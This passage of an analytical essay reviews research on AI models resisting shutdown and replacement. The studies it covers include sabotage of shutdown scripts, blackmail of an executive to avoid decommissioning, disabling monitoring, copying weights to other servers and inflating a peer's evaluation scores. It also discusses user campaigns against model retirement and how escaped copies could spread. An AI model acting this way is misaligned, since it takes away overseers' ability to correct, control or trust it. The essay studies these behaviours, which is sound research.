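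Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade extended the test to 13 models, and counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown brought this down to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and in 2 percent when the instruction took priority over all others. (Chin gives about 90 percent for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction. Palisade varied the position of the instruction as well as its wording, which may explain the difference.)

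Instrumental convergence predicts resistance here because the models had an unfinished task, had information about the threat and could access the script. Reinforcement could also produce this behavior. Palisade's researchers suggested that training on math and programming, which mainly rewards correct final answers, may teach models to get around obstacles, including some of their instructions.

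Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. A habit of finishing problems doesn't obviously explain this, because shutdown leaves the current problems unsolved whether or not it is permanent. A model with longer-lasting goals would lose more from a permanent shutdown. But a model that imitates characters who fear death might also resist a permanent shutdown more strongly.

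### Conflicting instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The user has asked the model to solve all the problems and also to let itself be shut down before it finishes. The model has to guess which request matters more, and sometimes guesses wrong.

A re-creation of Palisade's test ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, a stricter standard than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance. With no instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7 percent of runs. In the others it often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, actions that show little sign of a drive to survive. Compliance rose to 84 percent when the model was warned that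 it might receive a shutdown message and must comply. It reached 100 percent when the instructions also said that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda then made shutdown more consequential by telling the models that a newer model would replace them and that their own files would be wiped. All three still complied every time. This result doesn't show whether having a successor makes models more willing to be shut down, because they had always complied without one.

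Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tested whether resistance disappears once the task is finished. They went back to the original instructions but sent the shutdown request only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Instrumental convergence predicts this result, since a model with nothing left to do gains nothing by staying on. The explanation that models learned a habit of clearing obstacles predicts it too. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted at least occasionally, unless it cared more about following instructions.

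The models may also have doubted that the threat was real. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The share was 89 percent among failures that followed an explicit warning to comply.

A commenter on the forum where the post appeared objected that it had described instrumental convergence under another name. On this view, the model infers that staying on would help it finish its task, but usually gives explicit instructions priority. Better instructions suppress this reasoning in one case without removing it. One of the investigators replied by separating two claims. The narrow claim is that a model resists because shutdown would stop the specific task it has just received. The general claim is that reinforcement learning has given it a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice.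 The investigator thought the narrow claim and instruction-following together explained all the results, but didn't rule out the general claim.

The commenter is right that the results are consistent with instrumental convergence, since Bostrom's argument depends only on the narrow claim. The results are much weaker evidence that models have goals of their own, because the user supplied the goal in every run.

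Palisade's researchers largely agree. They attribute the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks, and they never claimed that it came from a wish to survive. They note that some models they tested still resisted when instructed to give shutdown priority. But they give this little weight, because a determined search can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior and another that produces it. It therefore matters how hard the researchers looked, and Palisade found resistance on about its second attempt. Palisade thinks the larger problem is that nobody can yet explain why a model behaves differently under different prompts.

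### Blackmail to protect a goal

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published Anthropic's study of what they called agentic misalignment. They gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to protect its goal. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive canceled the shutdown. ice-ice-bear (2026), a technology blog, gives a rate of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4. According to Chin, an instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

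The models' written reasoning often follows Omohundro's argument closely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model is assigned the goal of serving American interests. The model reasons that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, acknowledges that using the affair might count as blackmail, and decides that the stakes justify it, without mentioning any wish to live.

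Other tests suggest that the strength of the goal matters. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, which found that earlier results of this kind came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell almost to zero. OpenAI's o1 showed a similar pattern in tests by Apollo Research, which Chin summarizes. It tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 percent of runs when it had a strong goal and in less than 1 percent without one. When it had a strong goal and evidence that it would soon be replaced, it tried to copy itself in about 2 percent of runs.

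Instrumental convergence predicted this pattern, because a model loses more from an interruption when its goal matters more. But a model can also infer from a prompt that stresses a goal what its user wants, so a very obedient model might behave the same way. A model might also behave this way because it treats the prompt as the start of a thriller and continues the story.

### Imitation of human and fictional characters

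The imitation explanation is that a model resists shutdown because the people and machines it has read about would do so. Kutasov and colleagues now favor a version of it for the blackmail results. They considered three possible causes: that Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, that it had spread from training on other tasks, and that safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. On the last account, when Claude was running an email system, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what its pretraining led it to expect of an AI in such a story.

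One test, a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, changed only the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. A new name doesn't make the goal more valuable or sabotage more likely to succeed, so instrumental convergence doesn't predict the difference. The result shows that safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude. It is less clear what caused the misbehavior under other names, since Claude misbehaved fairly often under its own name too.

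Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Although the stories did not involve blackmail, training on them made the models blackmail less often. In a larger experiment, training on a mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This shows that training text can change how a model responds to a threat of shutdown, but it doesn't establish that other training text caused the original behavior.

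The evidence against the other two causes is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models behave better, whether or not they had first been trained on the new documents. But the reinforcement learning used tasks designed to teach harmlessness. The experiment didn't include the kind of training Palisade suspects, which rewards correct answers in math and programming.

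Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested imitation more directly by controlling models' training data from the beginning. They trained four models of nearly 7 billion weights each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most writing about AI, along with passages about sinister nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, to ordinary text. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes choices and choosing badly in one model's data but well in the other's.

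The models then answered questions that offered an AI assistant two actions. One of them, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would help with many possible goals. The table gives the share of answers that chose this misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| What the model read | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
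|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Most of these differences were in the direction we would expect if models imitate what they read. Good examples had a large effect that carried over to unfamiliar situations, while bad examples had a small effect that did not. After further training, however, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to train away later.

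Guessing would produce a rate of 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text may not have strongly favored either answer. The questions cover deception and flattery as well as survival, and the models only picked answers. The filter left in nearly everything people have written about their own fear of death, so the experiment provides little evidence about imitation of humans.

Imitation and instrumental reasoning can overlap, as when a model playing a loyal agent works out for itself that blackmail would save its mission. To separate the explanations, researchers could keep the goal and the threat the same but make the prompt less like a story. If resistance disappeared, imitation would be the better explanation. They could also keep the story but remove anything the model would lose by being shut down, for example by letting it finish its task first. If it still resisted, that would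 count against instrumental reasoning about that task. Imitation alone could not easily explain a model protecting its goal in ways that no story describes.

Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario in its reasoning as real than when it treated it as a test. A model knowingly playing a villain should attempt blackmail at least as readily when it thinks the scenario is a test. The finding fits better with the prediction that an agent protecting a goal will behave well when it thinks it is being tested. It could also mean that training had taught Claude how to behave in tests.

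Google's newer models show a different pattern. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* attributes Gemini's sabotage in simulated workplaces mainly to excessive role-playing and excessive pursuit of goals. When Gemini recognizes a scenario as fictional, it tends to play along, which can mean playing a misaligned AI. Excessive pursuit of goals leads it to ignore limits the user left unstated, and seems to increase as models become more capable. In one scenario, Gemini read a budget that recommended replacing it. Deleting a sentence about wiping its weights cut sabotage from 6.2 to 0.2 percent. That sentence was both the threat and the most dramatic part of the scenario, so the result fits either explanation.

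### Choosing between oneself and a replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests for self-preservation by comparing the advice a model gives in two roles. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company must decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scores up to 5 percentage points better on average. The model advises on the same figures twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The test doesn't ask models about self-preservation or give them anything to sabotage.

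A model may reasonably recommend against switching systems because a one-point gain doesn't justify the trouble, but it should then recommend the same thing in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues count self-preservation only when the model recommends keeping the old system while playing the old system, and installing the new one while playing the new one. A model that gave this pair of answers in 300 of the 1,000 scenarios would have a self-preservation rate of 30 percent.

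Thirteen of the 23 models tested had rates above 40 percent. The highest was 77.7 percent, for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering, and the lowest was 3.5 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models cited integration costs and operational risks that weren't in the scenario when they played the current system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they played the replacement. The bias was strongest when the two systems' scores were close.

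The scenarios contain no half-finished job, so a drive to complete the current task doesn't explain the bias. Instrumental convergence could explain it if the models had lasting goals that replacement would threaten. But the bias might also come from playing an assigned role, just as a lawyer can argue for either side without being motivated by survival. Asking the model to represent one of two office chairs would help show how much of the bias comes from advocacy.

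Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral adviser with no stake in the decision. At least in the most biased models, the replacement's advice generally matched the neutral advice, while the current system's did not. This suggests that most of the inconsistency came from the current system resisting replacement. In one detailed comparison, however, the neutral adviser also usually recommended keeping the current system when the scores were close. In those cases, the replacement's bias in its own favor contributed at least as much to the inconsistency.

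The researchers also changed how they described the successor. When they called the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one, the rate for one Qwen model fell from 76.6 to 67.9 percent. Calling it a competitor raised the rate to 81.4 percent. Instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist less when its successor is likely to share its goals. Hendrycks's account also predicts less resistance, because a fine-tuned version retains most of the old one's information. There is also an ordinary business reason to accept a fine-tuned version, since it should be easier to install. The researchers never told the model that its successor would finish a particular task, which would have been a better test of instrumental reasoning.

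The same description lowered the rate from 33.2 to 16.7 percent in a related model that reasons before it answers. That model's ordinary rate varied by about 15 points between runs, so much of the drop may be random variation.

Models also favored their own product lines when the researchers used real names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any challenger, including some with worse scores, so its very low rate of self-preservation may reflect deference more than good judgment. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether the other models' preference for their own product lines came from training text about product families or from deliberate training.

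### Protecting other models

Protecting another model does not help a model with its own task and may cause it to fail. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found this behavior in all eight models they tested. A model had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the files that held that agent's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown. It learned about its past work with the other agent from company documents or similar records.

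Some models inflated the other agent's scores, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when its past relationship with the other agent had been good. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. The models protected even uncooperative agents to some degree. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned task, so the criticism of the earlier blackmail tests doesn't apply to these tests.

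Models also protected themselves more when another agent was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials when it knew of a peer, and in 1 percent when it didn't. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a larger effect in a separate experiment, with the rate rising from 1 to 43 percent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. In Potter's study, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would leave its peer without a partner. A drive to complete tasks doesn't predict these increases, since the peer doesn't affect whether the task gets done.

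Hendrycks expected AIs to help one another and exclude people, partly because copies of a model are closely related. Instrumental convergence would lead two models to protect each other if they shared a long-term goal. A replication by other researchers, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, casts doubt on both explanations. It replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. Models that favored other AIs, or allies in a shared plan, should have treated the two differently.

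Imitation predicts this result better, because people in human writing often cover for colleagues, especially ones they like. According to Fortune (2026), Potter's team also suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Safety training could have produced such an aversion by rewarding kindness without specifying who should receive it. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. Neither study varied how closely related the two agents were, so neither shows whether models protect near copies of themselves more than unrelated models.

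Conflicting instructions are a poor explanation for at least some of these cases. In the replication, the reasoning of two Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI showed that when they protected a peer, they had usually noticed that this went against their instructions and gave a reason for doing it anyway. The measured rates are only approximate, however. The replication confirmed the direction of most of the original results, but its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. When Potter's team repeated its own test of that model, its results also changed.

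### Reinforcement learning and ability

If reinforcement learning causes resistance, models should resist more after more of it, at least when it rewards finishing tasks by any means. Consistent with this, an early questionnaire study by Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models with more training on human preferences expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, as Davaripour (2026) recounts in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it measured what older models said, not what they did.

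Later comparisons are mixed. In the tests by Migliarini and colleagues, the Qwen model with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning showed less than half the bias of the version without it. But a smaller Qwen model's bias rose from 41.6 to 85.6 percent when the researchers switched off its reasoning. This did not change the model's weights, so reasoning before answering may matter more than the training that taught it to reason. In the replication of Potter's work, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, had combined peer protection rates of 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percent at three successive stages of training after pretraining.

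The natural selection explanation predicts that the effect depends on which behavior earns reward. The mixed results are consistent with that prediction but don't strongly confirm it. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of how developers score interrupted attempts.

Instrumental convergence suggests that models that plan better should resist shutdown more, as long as they have goals worth protecting. The three most capable models in Palisade's test resisted the most. But in the replacement scenarios, bias had no clear relation to ability, and larger models in one Qwen family generally protected their peers less than smaller ones did. More capable models may be better at recognizing reasons to resist, but they may also be better at following instructions and recognizing a test.

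### What tests of single models cannot show about selection

Nearly all of these experiments examine one model at a time. Of Lewontin's three conditions, they provide good evidence only of variation, since self-preservation rates differed widely in the replacement scenarios. They provide little evidence of retention. The rate was 20.3 percent for GPT-5.1-Chat and 61.3 percent for its successor, GPT-5.2-Chat, so a new model can differ greatly from its predecessor. No test measured whether models gained or lost users because of their resistance.

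Testing a single model also can't show whether selection among earlier models produced its behavior. If a model sabotages a shutdown script, the behavior might have spread because people kept copying models that had it, or it might have first appeared in the latest training run. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to follow many models over several generations and record which ones developers kept. The simulation of 512 users and their AI assistants follows a changing population, but it concerns cooperation in games, not shutdown resistance.

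The Claude models provide the closest thing to a record of change over several generations. Anthropic changed its training after Opus 4 showed a high rate of blackmail in an evaluation, and The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the same evaluation. Boudry and Friederich's view predicts this, because developers, like breeders, can remove a fault they can see. But this evidence comes from one company, which had strong reasons to fix a widely publicized problem.

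Some evidence also supports Hendrycks's worry that developers may select for passing the test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the blackmail evaluation, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike those Sonnet 4.5 had trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Similarly, between the first and last stages of OLMo-3-7B's training, its rate of copying a peer's weights to another server fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, while its rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent.

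## Whether developers and users favor AI systems that are hard to switch off

Hendrycks predicted that AI systems which people find hard to switch off will outlast the others. AI companies retire models every few months, and their choices of which to retire offer a more direct check on this prediction than a test of any single model. A model can be hard to switch off because it resists or because people don't want to lose it, and Hendrycks expected both to help it last. He wrote that people would grow fond of AIs that are charming, funny or imitate a dead relative, and would be outraged if anyone proposed to destroy them. He thought people who relied on AI companions would also resist deactivating them, even if the companions had become dangerous in other ways.

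### The protests over GPT-4o

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 without notifying users in advance. In the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as GPT-5 arrived.

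Thousands of people protested within hours of GPT-4o's removal, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and to "watch usage" before deciding how long to keep it. By August 12 all paying users could choose it again.

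GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on February 13. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers preferred the model's warmth and needed time to move their work to another model. It also said that it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

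That figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If the figure covers all ChatGPT users, and one in twenty paid, then 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o did so. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch a sensitive conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked.

Even so, the protests extended GPT-4o's lifespan much more than its spread. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT 190 days after GPT-5 replaced it as the default. If GPT-4o had handled 0.1 percent of the service's use over those 190 days, the total would equal about four and a half hours of all ChatGPT use. Its share was probably higher at first, but the extra months still added little to the use it got during the 451 days when OpenAI had made it the default.

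OpenAI gave later models more of the warm personality that people missed in GPT-4o, but it still retired GPT-4o. GPT-5.1, one of the warmer models, left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, less than a month after GPT-4o did. Selection by users therefore favored a trait across successive models without protecting any one model for long.

The quality that made users defend GPT-4o also became a reason for some of its makers to want it gone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, and it later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and added, "I hope it dies soon."

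### What the protesters wanted to keep

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts runs to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style and the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. (A post could give two reasons.)

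These posts come from people who used the hashtag, so they can't show what most users thought. Lai's came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270, or nearly ten posts for each account. But they closely match Hendrycks's prediction about affection and outrage. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem.

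An AI system can appeal to users without having a drive to survive. People campaigned for GPT-4o's return because they liked how it talked, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the model tried to bring that return about. People have also campaigned to save inanimate objects, such as steam locomotives.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of self-preservation in the replacement scenarios by Migliarini and colleagues, but its users petitioned Anthropic to keep it. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* reports that some relied on it for emotional support and romance. Anthropic still set November 30, 2026, as the date for removing the model from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

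Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that OpenAI likewise confirmed a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026 while fans complained that its replacement was worse. Users' affection for a model can delay its retirement, but in none of these cases has it led the company to give up its power to retire the model.

### Dependence as protection

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API, which other companies use to build the model into their software. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027, as the date of its removal from the API, eleven months later.

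The versions that stayed were fixed, so businesses could build on them without the model changing. Wu notes that the API also offered the version then used in ChatGPT, which most protesters would have known, until OpenAI removed it on February 17, 2026, four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI published no fixed copy of that later version. It therefore first removed the version people had grown fond of and kept the ones that programs depended on.

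This fits Hendrycks's example of a system that lasts because a company has built it into its daily operations. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement why it left the API unchanged, but replacing a model inside a customer's program usually requires new tests and some rewriting. This kind of dependence can keep a model running without any resistance from the model, but only until customers have had time to move and the provider can switch it off.

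### Anthropic's promise to keep retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model when it retires it and record any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons for concern about retiring models:

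- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers still have a lot to learn from older models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

Anthropic's first reason is the closest thing to a case in which resisting shutdown improved a model's chances of survival. Its example is Claude Opus 4, whose weights Anthropic now keeps. But Anthropic also keeps the weights of its other released models, including any that didn't resist replacement. Selection requires differences in fitness, and a rule that treats every model alike doesn't create them. Stored weights also produce no further copies until someone runs them or builds on them.

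Anthropic says part of the solution to models resisting retirement is to train them to respond better to the prospect. Such training would make resistance less common in later models, even while the weights of the models that resisted remain in storage.

The promise to preserve a model's weights also addresses only some of the reasons it might have for resisting. A model that wanted to exist for its own sake would lose less by retirement if it expected someone to run it again. But Claude Opus 4 objected more strongly when its replacement didn't share its values, and stored weights can't advance those values. If instrumental convergence explains the behavior, preserving the weights should help much less than choosing a successor with similar goals.

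Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter for publishing essays. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose this model partly because many users loved it and partly because researchers found it interesting. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement, though it said it hoped its "spark" would live on in later models.

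Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias such answers, so they are poor evidence of what a model would do if it could avoid retirement. They do show what the company was rewarding, since it gave its most favorable treatment so far to a model that people found charming and that had accepted being retired. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

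### Training models to win an audience

Companies choose among models partly by how well they please people, so it matters which other traits come with that ability. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this by training language models to compete for an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models, playing customers, voters and readers, picked the messages they preferred, and training made the competing models more likely to write messages like the winning ones.

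The models became more persuasive and less honest, even though they were instructed to stick to the truth. In the results El and Zou highlight, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent while disinformation nearly tripled.

The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that competition rewards an AI for appearing useful. But it probably exaggerates the pressure in a real market, because the simulated customers never receive the product. Real customers can return a product that doesn't do what the advertisement said, and they can warn others.

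El and Zou also measured honesty toward an audience, and exaggerating a product's merits gives a model no more reason to resist being switched off. The finding would bear on self-preservation if models that mislead audiences also misled the people who decide which models to keep, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How cheating could pass between agents

Behavior could also spread among running AI agents without anyone training or copying a model. For example, if agents can see one another's work, one that cheats on its task might lead others to cheat.

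Suppose an honest agent has a 40 percent chance (an invented figure) of starting to cheat after it sees another agent cheat. If four honest agents see each new cheater's work, each cheater leads 1.6 others to cheat on average, and cheating spreads. If only two see it, the average is 0.8 and cheating tends to die out. How far cheating spreads would then depend heavily on which agents can see each other's work, which developers can control.

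A habit that spread in this way would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. It would also be harder to eliminate than a fault in one model, because other agents might copy the cheating before anyone noticed and stopped rewarding it.

But because the agents' weights wouldn't change, a habit picked up this way should last only as long as the conversations or shared records that carry it, unless developers train a later model on those records. Resistance to shutdown may also spread less easily than cheating, because cheating helps with nearly any scored task, while disabling a shutdown script helps only an agent about to be shut down. Potter and colleagues found that some models protected themselves more when they knew of a peer, but this doesn't show whether one agent's resistance leads others to resist.

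### Competition that improves alignment

Competition may also make models better behaved. Boudry points out that companies retrain models that deceive, and cites a post by the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are racing toward better alignment. Rinehart says that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time.

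Developers have a commercial incentive to build agents that stop when asked. Few businesses would pay for an agent that ignores such a request, and developers can sell obedient agents for more kinds of work. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update in April 2025 also supports Rinehart's argument, because the flattery might have kept some users coming back. The absence of blackmail by recent Claude models in the evaluation that Claude Opus 4 failed supports it too.

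Rising test scores are weaker evidence than they look, however, because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and behave worse elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Customers can also easily miss a tendency to resist shutdown, whereas the excessive flattery of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was obvious.

Demand for reliable AI gives companies a reason to make obedient models, but it can also make those models harder to retire, which Rinehart's argument leaves out. Lai found that people who used GPT-4o for work praised it as dependable and complained that GPT-5 was unreliable on complex tasks. They had spent time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their routines around it, so for such customers a reliable model is one that stays the same.

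### Copying that developers don't control

In all these cases, a company decided which models to run. Selection could work differently if AI systems copied themselves, or if anyone could copy them. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests.

An evolving population would also need copies to multiply faster than people delete them. If each copy made 0.8 new ones on average before someone deleted it, a hundred escaped copies would leave 80, those 80 would leave 64, and the line would die out after about 500 copies in all. If each made 1.2, the number would grow about sixfold in ten generations. A computer virus can spread this way because it is tiny and runs on almost any machine, but a large AI model needs expensive chips, whose owners are likely to notice unauthorized use.

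The copies would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions, which a file that always copies itself perfectly does not.

Open Forum correctly argues that current AI already has the ingredients for evolution, but today's models spread by pleasing people, as in the breeder scenario. Selection would much more directly favor being hard to switch off if copies had to escape from people trying to delete them.

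Publishing a model's weights is a more ordinary way for developers to lose control over who copies it, and GPT-4o's supporters have asked OpenAI to do this. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal that a campaigner known as BlueBeba posted on October 7, 2026. BlueBeba asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, and compared this to sharing a finished dish without the recipe. OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run the model. BlueBeba complained that the company considers GPT-4o too outdated to keep but too valuable to let anyone else have.

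Because OpenAI controlled the copies of GPT-4o, it could withdraw a faulty version in April 2025 and later end access to the model in ChatGPT in a single day. A developer can't do either once people have downloaded a model's weights, because they can go on using the files they have. If BlueBeba's proposal succeeded, GPT-4o would survive almost permanently because of its appeal to users, still without any effort by the model.

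When a developer publishes a model's weights, every running copy still has an owner who can switch it off, which is why Boudry counts open-weight models as domesticated by many breeders. But the original developer then screens only part of the copying. In the earlier example, people copied hard-to-switch-off agents 1.2 times as often as others, and screening by developers lowered that rate to 0.9. If more than a third of all copying went unscreened, the average rate would rise above 1 and the trait would spread, even if developers still screened most of the copying.

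Those rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that people who download a model don't screen it themselves. Many would, because someone who can't get an agent to stop on their own computer has a good reason to delete it and try another.
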